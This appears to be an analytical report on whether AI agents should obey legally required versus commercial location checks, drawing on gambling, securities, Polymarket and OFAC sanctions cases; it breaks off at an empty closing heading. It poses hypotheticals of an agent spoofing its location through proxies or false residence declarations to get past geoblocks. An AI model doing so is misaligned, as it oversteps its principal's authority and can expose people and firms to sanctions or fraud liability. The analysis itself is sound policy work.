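# Legally required and commercial location checks: which should bind an AI agent?

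## What is a location check, and how can an AI agent give a false location?

Many websites and apps use a visitor's apparent location to decide what to offer and at what price. This is called a location check. The apparent location is where the site infers the visitor to be, which may differ from where the visitor is. The law requires some location checks, while others exist because a firm prefers to sell different things in different countries. AI agents, which are programs that operate browsers and other tools, now encounter both kinds when doing tasks for people.

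Suppose a woman in Dublin asks an AI agent to buy a season pass on an American sports app. The agent selects the pass and gets the message "not available in your region", with no reason given. It has a tool that can make its connection appear to come from Chicago. The app streams matches and takes bets, so the refusal could be due to a gambling licence, a broadcasting contract that covers only the United States, or the company's failure to set up payment with Irish cards. One possible rule is that the agent may use the tool unless a law requires the refusal.

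### From a "borderless" internet to routine checks

In the mid-1990s, many people who wrote about the internet thought that refusals of this kind were neither workable nor legitimate. Barlow (1996) wrote *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* in response to a US telecommunications act that the president had signed the day before. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather" (reprinted in Boing Boing, 2016). Johnson and Post argued in scholarly terms that communication across borders undermines both the feasibility and the legitimacy of laws tied to territory. Some judges agreed. Goldman, in *Geolocation and A Bordered Cyberspace*, recalls a 1997 case in which a US court struck down a state law on online pornography, and the judge remarked that "Geography is a virtually meaningless construct on the Internet."

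Three years later a judge in Paris took the opposite view. Yahoo's American auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, whose display is an offence in France, and Yahoo argued that it had no technical means of keeping French visitors out. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out what three experts told the court. The French association of access providers reported that about 79% of its members' connections carried addresses recognisable as French, and a survey found that those members served 87% of home users, so a site could recognise roughly 70% of French visitors. Those it would miss included AOL subscribers, whose addresses seemed to be in Virginia, staff on large company networks, and people who used "anonymizer" sites to hide.

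Two of the experts thought that asking the ambiguous visitors to declare their nationality would bring the success rate close to 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's core protocols, objected that users could lie. The judge was not persuaded, partly because Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to French visitors and so could evidently identify them. He also noted that an auction site receives the delivery address. He gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that.

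Kerr, reviewing Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?*, describes the Yahoo case as one of nine examples the book uses to argue that government regulation has made the internet increasingly "bordered". Goldman expected satellite positioning to complete this change, because once ordinary devices reported their locations, governments could force sites to act on them. That forecast has come true for some trades. US betting sites now check a gambler's location at every online bet, according to *VPNs are not Kryptonite to age assurance* (2025), a briefing from the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body of firms that sell age checks.

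### How sites infer location, and how well

The cheapest signal is the internet address, or IP address, the number that a connection must reveal so that the site can reply to it. Firms such as MaxMind and IPinfo supply databases that assign one location to each range of addresses. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of these databases against 37,302 observations in 175 countries for which they had independent coordinates. Each database named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. (Two of them put 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.)

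IP addresses are much less reliable for finding a device's location within a country, especially for phones. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, where about 70% of the address ranges span more than 100 km. In Africa, 66 to 72% of observations were off by more than 100 km, compared with 9 to 20% in Europe. An IP address is therefore usually good enough for a rule that stops at a national border, but a poor guide for one that stops at a state line, as American gambling rules do.

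These error rates also describe visitors who are not hiding their location. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in several places, to exclude shared connections and VPNs. *The VPN Fallacy revisited*, from the Age Verification Providers Association, argues that an internet address alone no longer reliably shows where a user is. The two are consistent, because a database can locate an address correctly while the person using it is somewhere else.

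A site can instead ask the device for its position, if the user gives permission. Phones and browsers work this out from GPS satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. The US government's page *GPS Accuracy* reports that smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky, and less accurate near buildings or indoors. The Age Verification Providers Association claims 98 to 99% country-level accuracy, which is no better than Nabi and colleagues found for plain IP addresses. But device location is more precise within a country and does not depend on the route the traffic takes.

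Device location is still only what the device reports. W3C's *Geolocation API* (2022), the standard browsers use to pass location to websites, lists user input as a possible source and warns that "no guarantee is given that the API returns the device's actual location". W3C kept that warning when it revised the standard in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *W3C updates Geolocation API standard* (2026). Each position comes with a radius in metres at 95% confidence, but the radius reflects measurement error, not the chance that the location was faked. Users can also lawfully and openly share only an approximate location, using a setting described in PPC Land's *Chrome on Android now lets users share approximate location with websites*.

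Billing and delivery addresses are harder to invent, because a card payment may fail or a parcel may not arrive. But they show where someone banks or receives post, and a Dubliner on holiday in Chicago still has an Irish card. The user's own declaration costs the site almost nothing but is the weakest evidence. Goldman calls it unreliable, and a nuisance if every site has to ask. Operators with a lot at stake combine signals. The Age Verification Providers Association lists the phone's SIM card, the time zone, the currency and the app-store region among the clues that can expose a doubtful address.

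### VPNs, proxies and browsers for agents

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, which passes it on to the open internet. A proxy is a server that forwards a user's requests. With either, the website receives that server's address instead of the user's. Most reasons for using them are unrelated to location checks. People want privacy or safety on public Wi-Fi, and firms need a secure way for staff to work from home. Even the Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell checks that VPNs can weaken, calls VPN use legitimate and often advisable for most adults.

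Sites can detect VPNs by comparing a visitor's address with lists of known VPN servers, as Netflix and the BBC do. The association puts the accuracy of such lists at 95 to 99% for the major providers. A VPN server may also not be in the country its provider advertises. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) tested whether 221 exit addresses from four large providers in 14 countries were where the providers advertised them. Of these, 48 (21.7%) failed, 24 in a database lookup and another 24 in a timing test from a nearby machine. The tests were deliberately strict, so some of the 48 may have been in the right country.

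The legal scholar Marketa Trimble (2011) defines "cybertravel" by its effect, as acts that make a site's location tools place the user somewhere other than where the user is. This report defines "location spoofing" by its purpose as well, as deliberately making the apparent location false in order to pass a location check. An employee whose company network connects to the internet from another country has a false apparent location but is not spoofing.

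That difference matters for AI agents because a false location can be the default. Browser Use, a firm that hosts browsers for agents, sends their traffic through a residential address in the United States unless the customer chooses otherwise, so that a website "sees the proxy's location—not your server's". The Dublin woman's agent would have looked American on that service and might never have met the refusal. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar feature. Its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026), lists uses that include reaching geo-restricted content, checking regional prices, and routing traffic for hospitals and banks that must use their own audited networks. An agent is spoofing if it switches country to get past a "not available in your region" message, but not if it merely starts out behind a proxy, even though it often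 runs in a data centre far from the person it serves.

### Agent, principal and the legal-requirement test

That person or firm is the agent's principal. The terms "agent" and "principal" are borrowed from the law of agency, in which, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains, one party agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent in the common-law sense, and uses agency law as a framework for analysis.

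Agency law is useful here because it has long dealt with acts that the principal never spelled out. An agent may have implied authority to take reasonable steps towards the goal, but it is hard to say which steps are reasonable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an AI agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The woman in Dublin asked only for a season pass, and it is not obvious that her request implied authority to pretend that she was in Chicago.

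There are two kinds of location check, which differ in why the site operator (the firm that runs the site and its check) uses them. A regulatory geofence is a location check that the operator runs because a law, licence or regulator requires it, such as the test that an American betting site applies before each wager. A commercial geoblock is a location check that the operator runs for its own reasons, such as licensing or pricing. For example, a streaming service that holds the rights to a series only in Canada may hide it from viewers everywhere else.

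The legal-requirement test is the proposal that an AI agent must respect regulatory geofences but may pass commercial geoblocks, by spoofing its location if necessary. It is appealing because legislatures and regulators, unlike a pricing department, answer to the public. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case for building AI systems that comply with law on that kind of legitimacy. It leaves open which country's laws should count, and whether those include public law, private law or both.

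The legal-requirement test most closely resembles a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as a rule that an agent should refuse illegal actions even when they would serve its principal. That rule depends on whether the agent's own act is illegal, while the legal-requirement test depends on whether the operator had a legal duty to run the check.

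### Four senses of "binding"

Much of the confusion about location checks comes from the word "binding", which can mean any of four things.

1. Public law binds the site operator. The Paris order did this to Yahoo, with a daily penalty attached. The practical reach of such a duty is limited, since a country can enforce its rules only against firms with assets in its territory, as Goldsmith wrote of the Yahoo case.
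2. Public law binds the visitor. The Paris court also made Yahoo's French subsidiary warn visitors that they must leave pages that broke French law or face penalties themselves.
3. A contract binds the visitor. A site's terms of use may forbid false locations, though a visitor may never have read them. Yahoo France put its warning into terms that sat behind a link labelled "Find out about Yahoo!", and the experts doubted that the label told anyone what lay there.
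4. Anti-circumvention or computer-misuse law binds the visitor. Anti-circumvention law forbids getting round technical measures that protect copyright works, and computer-misuse law forbids unauthorised access to computers. Nowicki, in a student note on cybertravel, concedes that the plain language of the US statute seems to outlaw the copyright-infringing sort.

A single check can bind in one of these senses and not in the others. A gambling law might impose duties on the betting site but not on the gambler. No statute requires the streaming service's geoblock, but it may still bind the viewer through the terms of use or copyright law. The legal-requirement test depends only on the operator's duty under public law, so it could permit an agent to go ahead at the streaming site when the law-following rule would forbid it.

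## What location checks do gambling and financial laws require, and whom do they bind?

Gambling and financial laws set the clearest regulatory geofences, and they put the duty to check almost entirely on the business. A customer who gets around the check usually risks losing money or an account but is unlikely to be prosecuted.

### New Jersey's online casinos

New Jersey's casinos have taken bets online since November 2013. The statute initially authorised this for ten years, according to a later rule proposal from the state's regulator, the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement. Regulations in the New Jersey Administrative Code, *General requirements for Internet and mobile gaming*, require the gaming system to detect a player's physical location at log-in, and then as often as the operator's regulator-approved plan specifies. If the player is not in a permitted location, the system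 must refuse wagers until they are.

In New Jersey, the interval between location checks depends on each operator's plan, so the claim that American betting sites check location at every bet is slightly too strong there. A sports betting rule that Maryland Lottery and Gaming (2025) proposed comes closer to requiring this, because platforms would have to confirm that a bettor is in Maryland when placing the wager and block the attempt otherwise.

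New Jersey requires players to be physically in the state but not to live there, so a Californian on holiday in Atlantic City may play. For a separate category called mobile gaming, the player must stay on the property of a casino hotel, which includes the swimming pool but not the parking garage. An IP address is far too coarse to show whether a player is within that boundary, so operators rely on several signals, including data from mobile phone masts.

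The code allows bets from outside New Jersey if they are consistent with federal law and the law of the place where the player is, or if New Jersey has a reciprocal agreement that covers them. The operator therefore has to know which agreements are in force as well as where the player is.

The rule also covers only wagers. It does not require a casino to turn away someone in Nevada who wants to read the rules of a game or check a balance, or an agent that looks up odds from outside the state. If the sports app in the Dublin example refused to sell a season pass because of a gambling rule like New Jersey's, it refused more than the rule required.

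### Who pays when the check fails

Regulators have penalised both the firms that run the checks and the players who get past them. In the summer of 2018, a gambler in Nevada reached the Hard Rock casino's New Jersey website and lost $29. Associated Press' *The costliest $29 they'll ever win* (2019) reports that New Jersey then fined the casino's technology supplier, Gaming Innovation Group, $25,000. The regulator said the company had not ensured that its own server made the final decision about the player's location. According to the Associated Press, the company called the incident a one-off and fixed the flaw the next day.

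New Jersey regulators took more than $90,000 from a California man who had funded and used accounts with two of the state's casino operators from outside the state, according to a 2019 report carried by iNFOnews. The case dated from February 2014, when the location technology was three months old. The accounts held nearly $93,000, and regulators let him keep $2,500 in return for his cooperation and a settlement. His forfeiture was the largest of six that the state announced that week. The others included cases of betting by people under 21 and by people on a self-exclusion list. The report mentions no criminal charge against him and adds that the casinos could face fines for taking his bets.

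The section of the code that requires the location check sets no penalty for players who defeat it, but their contract with the casino binds them. The casino's terms must forbid betting from outside New Jersey, and players must consent to having their location monitored. A player who fakes a location therefore breaks the terms, and the forfeiture case suggests that the regulator will also treat the bets as unlawful and take the player's balance.

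### The federal warning and the Wire Act

New Jersey casinos must also warn players that betting through a New Jersey casino from outside the state is a federal offence, unless the regulator has authorised it. The code bases this warning on two federal statutes, the Wire Act and a later law on payments for internet gambling.

The warning seems broader than the statutes. The Wire Act applies to a person "engaged in the business of betting or wagering" who knowingly uses a wire to transmit bets across state or national borders, which describes a bookmaker but not an ordinary player. The payments law similarly forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful internet bets. A federal appeals court also held in *New Hampshire Lottery Commission v. Rosen* (2021) that the Wire Act covers only sporting events and contests, so it may not apply to online blackjack.

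A casual player who bets from the wrong state therefore seems unlikely to commit an offence under either statute. A firm that took bets from many customers and placed them through a fleet of AI agents could be in a different position, because it starts to look like a betting business. Other laws, such as those on fraud, might apply to a particular lie. But the Wire Act gives little reason to think that the location check binds the player directly.

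The New Jersey code also requires a casino's terms to prohibit players from using "automated computerized software", such as a bot, to play, and from letting anyone else use their account. An agent that places bets for a woman sitting in Newark would probably break the ban on automated software, even if she passes every location check honestly. The legal-requirement test would miss this because it covers only location.

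### Securities and the buyer who lies

US law generally requires a company to register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public. Regulation S exempts sales outside the country, subject to two main conditions. First, the buyer must be outside the United States when placing the order, or the seller must reasonably believe so. Second, nobody may direct selling efforts at the American market.

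The web made the second condition difficult, because people in Ohio can just as easily read a page that a Frankfurt company writes for German investors. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998) addressed this problem. As FindLaw summarises it, a seller can keep the exemption by stating prominently that the offer is only for people outside the United States and by adopting procedures reasonably designed to prevent sales to "U.S. persons". Asking for a postal address or telephone number before the sale is one such procedure. Whether an individual is a US person depends on residence, so a French citizen who lives in Boston is one and an American who has settled in Lisbon is not.

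The SEC recognised that Americans might evade a seller's checks by giving a false answer about where they live, using a foreign address, or buying through someone abroad. If a US person does this despite adequate procedures, the SEC will not later treat the offer as having targeted the United States. The seller loses that protection if there were signs that the buyer was a US person, such as a payment from an American bank or a US taxpayer number. When such signs appear, the SEC expects the seller to verify the buyer's residence before going ahead.

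This guidance protects honest sellers and sets no penalty for buyers. The buyer's main risk is owning an unregistered security that may be difficult to resell in the United States. Having lied to get it also would not help the buyer in a later dispute with the seller.

A New Jersey casino has to find out where the player is, while an offshore issuer may be able to rely, within reason, on what the buyer tells it. An agent acting for the Boston resident could defeat the issuer's check without changing its network connection, by ticking a box that says its principal lives abroad. That is still location spoofing, and it is harder to excuse as a technical workaround because it is also a plain false statement.

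### Polymarket and the order to keep Americans out

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Polymarket, which opened in June 2020, is the best test of how financial geofences work in practice, because several regulators have acted against it and many of its customers seem to have got round the resulting geofences.

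The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American derivatives markets, acted first. In January 2022 it found that Blockratize, the company behind Polymarket, had offered binary options (contracts that pay a fixed sum or nothing) without the registration required of a trading venue. Blockratize agreed to an order to stop offering the contracts unless it complied with US law. It paid $1.4 million, and Polymarket agreed to block US users, according to Biometric Update's *Polymarket’s VPN crackdown puts prediction market ID controls under scrutiny*. Eight days after the order, the site's terms of use named a new operator, a Panamanian company called Adventure One, which licensed Blockratize's software. NPR (2026) looked for the company's Panama headquarters and found it hard to locate.

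The political climate has since changed. NPR reports that the Justice Department dropped an investigation into Polymarket within months of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and that Donald Trump Jr. became an adviser to the company. Fortune reported in December 2025 that Polymarket was returning to the United States with a new app, beginning with sports. The US service is a separate exchange that the CFTC supervises. It served more than 40 states by mid-2026, according to BeInCrypto's *US Traders Fuel 25% of Tracked Offshore Prediction Market Volume*, although a Nevada court had issued an injunction against Polymarket and Minnesota had passed a ban.

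The main international site was still closed to Americans in May 2026 under the 2022 settlement. An American who asks an agent to trade "on Polymarket" could mean either of two services, and only one is allowed to accept the order. If the international site refuses the order, the agent can suggest a lawful alternative in most states.

An American who trades on Polymarket may be breaking the law as well as the company's terms. The 2022 order bound the company, but section 2(e) of the Commodity Exchange Act makes it unlawful for most individuals to enter into a swap, a broad class of derivative, anywhere except on a registered exchange. If event contracts are swaps, as the CFTC maintains but the courts are still disputing, the rule covers the trader as well as the venue. Enforcement has concentrated on venues. The CFTC did bring a case against one American who traded on Polymarket, a soldier,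 but Biometric Update describes the charge as insider trading with classified information about a military or security event. The legal risk to an ordinary trader therefore appears small but not zero.

### Ontario's settlement

Canadian rules prohibit selling short-term binary options to individuals. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Settlement Agreement*, signed in March 2025, Polymarket was open to Ontario residents for almost three years, and they needed only a cryptocurrency wallet or an email address to start trading. The site received 28,454 visitors whose location data matched Ontario and earned an estimated US$22,966.75 from trading there.

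The companies behind Polymarket admitted a breach in Ontario because they had offered the contracts to residents and let them trade, even though they had not aimed any advertising at the province. Under the SEC's 1998 guidance, by contrast, the absence of targeting can help an offshore seller avoid American registration rules. The Polymarket companies agreed to hand over the estimated revenue and pay a penalty of C$200,000 plus C$25,000 in costs, subject to approval by Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal.

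They also agreed to keep Ontario residents out permanently. The terms of use must state the ban, and the site must have controls that stop residents from depositing money or opening new positions. Residents may still close positions they already hold. A senior officer must certify after one year and again after two that the ban and controls remain in place. The agreement imposes nothing on the people who traded.

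The undertaking covers residents of Ontario, but the restriction Polymarket introduced in May 2023 applies to Ontario IP addresses. A Toronto resident visiting Montreal could pass the check without any deception and still be covered by the undertaking, so an agent cannot infer from a successful location check that its principal is allowed to trade. The check would also block a Montreal resident visiting Toronto, although the block is intended for Ontario residents.

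### Polymarket's rules for software

Polymarket has a website for people and a programming interface (API) through which software places orders. An AI agent could use either. In its current documentation for builders, the company divides restricted places into three groups. It gives legal requirements and international sanctions as its reasons for the restrictions.

- In places under US sanctions, Polymarket blocks all trading on the website and the API. Users cannot even close existing positions.
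- In a second group, which Polymarket restricts for regulatory reasons, users can close positions but not open them, again on both the website and the API.
- In a third group, also restricted for regulatory reasons, the same close-only rule applies on the website but the API has no restriction.

An earlier version, Polymarket's *Geographic Restrictions*, from June 2026 or earlier, listed 35 countries and territories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, along with Ontario and three regions of Ukraine. Japan was the only country where the restriction applied only to the website.

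Japan is a hard case for the legal-requirement test. Polymarket's website would have refused a trader in Tokyo, but its API would have accepted the same trade from an agent acting for that trader from the same address. The agent would not have lied about location, but it would have made a trade that Polymarket, citing regulatory reasons, refused to the same person on its website. Perhaps the company thinks that Japanese law is concerned with services for the general public and that API users are professionals, or perhaps it was only being cautious on the website. The documentation does not explain the difference, so a reader cannot tell whether the law requires a restriction that covers the website but not the API.

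The location of equipment matters much less to Polymarket than to New Jersey, which requires a casino's primary servers to be in Atlantic City. Polymarket's primary servers are in Amazon's London region, although the June list blocked traders in the United Kingdom. Traders who pass an identity check can place their own machines in that region for faster access. Polymarket does not offer this access to third-party applications that execute trades for end users, a description that would fit many AI agents.

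Polymarket has a more explicit rule for Perps, its futures contracts with no expiry date. Firms that build on Perps must verify the end user's location before placing an order, and must block orders from listed places rather than just show a warning. Polymarket tells them to apply the same check to "programmatic strategies that act on behalf of a user". The list for Perps is shorter, but it includes the United States and all of Canada.

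This is the clearest rule on agents in any of these regimes. The builder has to check the principal's location, so running an agent in a permitted country does not help a principal in New York. However, the rule covers only Perps, and it is an instruction from Polymarket to its business partners, which the company adopted to meet its own legal duties. In its general documentation, Polymarket also tells builders to verify location, but the tool it supplies looks up the IP address that sends the request. If the agent runs in a data centre, that address may be nowhere near the principal.

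### How well the Polymarket check works

For years, the main barrier keeping Americans off Polymarket's international site was an IP address check, which a VPN could defeat. In the first half of 2026, Polymarket began blocking known VPN addresses and flagging accounts that showed signs of evasion, according to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Cracks Down on VPN Users as Legal Pressure Intensifies*, which relays a report in The Information. It also asked users to prove their identity if they held unusually large positions or moved large sums in and out quickly. Biometric Update adds that VPN users could have their accounts suspended.

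Polymarket had reasons to act besides its American settlement. More than 30 jurisdictions had restricted or banned prediction markets by then, and Spain had told internet providers to block Polymarket. American authorities had also charged two cryptocurrency exchanges, KuCoin and Binance, with letting Americans trade without the required identity checks, and the CFTC cited cases in which Binance had advised US customers on using VPNs. A firm that knowingly profits from users evading its location check can end up in as much trouble as one with no check.

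The best-known estimate of the leak comes from Crane & Zeng Consulting, the firm of the statistician Harry Crane. It attributes about 30% of the international site's volume to users in the United States. The site handled $55.6 billion in the year from May 2025 to April 2026, so the central estimate is about $16.7 billion. The range is wide, from $10.6 billion to $26.7 billion, or 19 to 48% of the total. (A higher figure of $34 billion, which some coverage attaches to Polymarket, is the upper estimate for all the offshore markets in the study, as the passage that BeInCrypto quotes makes clear.)

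Nobody can count these users directly, because those who hide their location look foreign to the site. Chepkova (2026) explains in *The CFTC’s New Rulebook Doesn’t Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market* that the study's estimate of their share is instead based on the mix of sports people bet on and the hours at which they traded. Heavy betting on American sports during American waking hours is reasonable evidence of American customers, but Canadians share those time zones and many of those sports, and trading software can run at all hours. Volume is also a poor guide to the number of people, because a few large traders can account for much of it.

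The Coalition for Prediction Markets, which commissioned the study, also had an interest in the result. Edelstein (2025), in *Prediction Markets Announce Their Own Trade Group*, names Kalshi and Crypto.com as its leaders. Polymarket was not a member when the group started. Kalshi, which operates under CFTC rules, has argued that strict regulation of exchanges like itself will drive customers offshore, and a large estimate of offshore trading supports that argument. The 30% is best treated as a rough figure. But even the bottom of the range would mean that Americans placed nearly a fifth of the trades by value on a site that had agreed to exclude them.

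Most of that activity predates the tighter controls, so the share may have fallen since. The table compares the regimes by who must check location, what kind of location matters and what a visitor risks by getting past the check.

| Regime | Who must check | What counts as location | What the visitor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey online casinos | The casino licensee, with its technology supplier | Physical presence in the state, or on casino property for mobile gaming | Refused bets, breach of terms and loss of the account balance |
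| Federal Wire Act | Nobody in particular, but betting businesses must not transmit unlawful bets | Whether the bet crosses a state or national border | Probably nothing for an ordinary player |
| Regulation S and the SEC's 1998 guidance | The seller of the securities | Being outside the US when ordering, and residence abroad | Securities that are hard to resell, and a weak position in a dispute |
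| CFTC order on Polymarket's international site | Polymarket | Being in the US, which the site judges mainly by IP address | Account suspension, and a possible breach of the Commodity Exchange Act |
| Ontario's settlement with Polymarket | The companies behind Polymarket | Residence in Ontario, which the site judges by IP address | Breach of terms and a bar on opening new positions |
| Polymarket's rule for Perps | The firm whose software places the order | The end user's location | A refused order |

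## What do sanctions and data location laws require, and can an assistant be liable?

Sanctions law applies to more people than the gambling and securities rules do. A firm can break it by helping a customer get past another firm's location check, and in 2025 the US government penalised a company whose support staff had done so. The company that deploys an AI system can be fined, although the system itself cannot. Data location laws differ in that an agent can break them without encountering a location check.

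### Why sanctions lead firms to block by location

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers American economic sanctions. Some sanctions target named people and companies. Others restrict nearly all trade with a whole country, and these lead firms to check location. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR) forbid any US person, wherever located, to supply goods, technology or services to Iran without authorisation.

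Civil liability is strict, meaning OFAC can penalise a firm that did not know it was doing anything prohibited, as JD Supra's *New OFAC Guidance Raises the Stakes for Crypto Industry* explains. Trying to comply is not a complete defence. The broker TradeStation had two tiers of blocking by IP address, but its controls failed and it served customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea between June 2021 and June 2022, according to Willkie (2026). TradeStation still had to pay a settlement, even though it reported the failures itself.

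OFAC has told firms what kind of check it expects. Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021) describes its advice to cryptocurrency companies, which includes screening for the addresses of known VPN servers and looking for "improbable logins", such as a user who appears in the United States and shortly afterwards in Japan. OFAC also wants firms to use other clues they already hold, such as information in email addresses. (An agent in an American data centre could produce an improbable login quite innocently, if its principal had just logged in from Tokyo.)

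This is advice, and OFAC accepts that no single compliance programme suits every business. New Jersey orders its casinos to run a location check, whereas sanctions law forbids providing the service and leaves firms to decide how to comply. The legal-requirement test must therefore cover checks that a firm runs to avoid breaking a prohibition, such as Polymarket's block on sanctioned places, as well as checks that a rule expressly orders. Otherwise, an agent could treat a sanctions block as the firm's own choice and bypass it, even though a firm without the block is liable for every prohibited transaction it lets through. This wider reading makes the test harder to apply, because some firms block more than sanctions require.

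### Evading a sanction and causing a violation

Two further prohibitions in the Iran rules matter for anyone who helps with location spoofing. Section 560.203 forbids any transaction that evades the rules, is meant to evade them, or causes a violation of them. Section 560.208 forbids US persons from facilitating a foreigner's transaction if the rules would prohibit a US person from carrying it out.

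Suppose a man in Tehran uses a VPN to trade on an American exchange that blocks Iran. The exchange has supplied a prohibited service, and he has caused it to do so. Section 560.203 is not limited to US persons, and Steptoe's *OFAC Issues Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* notes that, under OFAC's guidance, sanctions can apply to non-US persons. So he appears to have broken the rule, unlike the New Jersey gambler, whom the Wire Act probably does not reach. OFAC would have great difficulty collecting a penalty from him, but much less difficulty collecting one from a Nebraska company that had told him to use the VPN.

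Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), anyone who violates a prohibition or causes a violation faces a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the penalty rules that CustomsMobile reproduces. Wilful violation, or aiding and abetting one, is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

None of this makes VPNs unlawful. American policy is to help Iranians get around their government's censorship, and OFAC (2024) allows firms to supply people in Iran with VPN software and anti-censorship tools, subject to conditions. OFAC suspended several other Iran licences in August and September 2026, including those for academic exchanges, personal remittances and aircraft safety. *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (OFAC, 2026) does not list the communications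 licence.

An assistant may therefore be allowed to explain to a student in Isfahan how a VPN can reach a news site that Iran censors, but forbidden to recommend the same VPN to her for reaching an American cryptocurrency exchange. A developer that banned all help with VPNs to prevent the second use would also block the first, so the agent has to consider which service the user wants to reach.

### The Exodus settlement

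The closest precedent for an AI assistant involves human support staff. Exodus Movement, a company based in Omaha, Nebraska, makes a free software wallet for holding cryptocurrency. It does not hold customers' money or process their trades. The wallet connected users to outside exchanges, and Exodus earned a fee on each trade. Customers emailed the support team with problems, and the team's standard advice included using a VPN for privacy and security.

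OFAC (2025) found that the Exodus team helped users in Iran 254 times between October 2017 and January 2019. These users had told Exodus where they were. The company's terms of use barred people in embargoed countries from using the wallet, but Exodus had not trained its staff on this restriction, and for much of the period it had no other way to keep them out.

In April 2018 an Exodus partner that OFAC calls Exchange A announced it would vary its services by country to comply with US regulations. It then began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and Exodus received a surge of complaints from users in Iran. On 16 May the chief executive of Exodus said in reply to an inquiry that the exchange was probably blocking these customers because of sanctions. Management and support staff shared that understanding.

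The support team continued to help users in Iran. On 20 May a representative apologised to one user, said the new restriction was due to American law, and mentioned that some Iranian customers had still managed to trade through a VPN. Three days later the team told another user that the reason was "trade sanctions between the USA and Iran". When this user asked about VPNs, another representative replied that the exchange would probably not be able to tell that a VPN user was in Iran.

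OFAC counted 12 occasions on which Exodus staff explained that exchanges barred Iranians because of US sanctions or US law, but still recommended a VPN. It treated all 254 acts of support as apparent breaches of the ban on supplying services to Iran, and the 12 as apparent breaches of section 560.203 as well. The exchange had been trying to obey the law, and Exodus's advice defeated its check. DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) suggests that Exodus may have been liable for causing another American firm to violate sanctions.

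Exodus settled with OFAC in December 2025 for $3,103,360. In the agreement, Exodus does not admit the violations, and OFAC makes no final determination that they occurred. The case is good evidence of how OFAC reads its rules, but no court has tested that reading.

### What knowing the reason cost

OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the firm reported itself and whether the violation was "egregious". Exodus had not reported itself. In such cases, the base penalty for an egregious violation is the statutory maximum. For any other violation, it is a scheduled amount that rises with the value of the transaction. The current schedule, published by eCFR, begins at $1,000 for transactions worth less than $1,000.

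- For the 12 egregious acts, the base was 12 × $377,700 = $4,532,400.
- For the other 242, it was 242 × $1,000 = $242,000.

The base penalty was $4,774,400, and 12 of the 254 emails or conversations accounted for 95% of it. If OFAC had treated all 254 as ordinary violations at $1,000 each, the total would have been $254,000. The final settlement was 65% of the base penalty. OFAC gave Exodus credit for its cooperation, its small size at the time and the millions of dollars it had since spent on compliance. Exodus agreed to pay $2,473,360 to the Treasury and to spend the remaining $630,000 on further compliance controls.

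The 12 cases stood out because staff knew that the law was the reason for the block and helped the user past it. Neither knowledge of the user's location nor VPN advice alone explains the gap between $377,700 and $1,000, because staff generally knew the location in the other cases too and regularly gave VPN advice to users in Iran for privacy and technical problems. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, OFAC puts particular emphasis on wilfulness and awareness when it decides whether a case is egregious.

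The staff's knowledge explains only part of the difference. OFAC also considers harm to the sanctions programme, and the 12 acts did more harm because they undid a block that had been working. But OFAC would probably have treated getting a user past the block less severely if the staff had sincerely believed that the exchange was having technical trouble.

### ShapeShift and the failure to look

Three months earlier, OFAC (2025) had settled with ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange. The company had no sanctions programme, though nobody there is said to have coached users. Between December 2016 and October 2018 it carried out 17,183 trades, worth about $12.6 million, with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. About 98% of the trades involved Iran.

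ShapeShift had IP addresses for at least some of its users and conceded that it collected no other indication of their location. It did not screen the addresses until OFAC sent it a subpoena. OFAC held that the addresses gave the company reason to know where these users were, but classed the case as non-egregious.

| Conduct | Apparent violations | Base penalty for each | Total base penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
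| Exodus staff recommended VPNs knowing that the law was behind the block | 12 | $377,700 | $4,532,400 |
| Exodus staff gave other support to users in Iran | 242 | $1,000 | $242,000 |
| ShapeShift traded without screening | 17,183 | About $2,300 on average | $39,515,000 |

The ShapeShift average is above $1,000 because some of its trades were large enough to fall under the higher steps of the schedule. At the egregious rate, the same trades would have had a base penalty of roughly $6.5 billion. ShapeShift paid $750,000, less than 2% of its actual base penalty, partly because it had closed and had few assets. Final payments are therefore a poor guide to how seriously OFAC took each case, and base penalties are a better one.

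ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland, but OFAC treated it as subject to American jurisdiction because its headquarters, its leaders and the engineers who maintained its software were in the United States. An AI company run from the United States likewise could not expect to escape American sanctions law by incorporating its agent business in Switzerland.

### From support staff to an AI assistant

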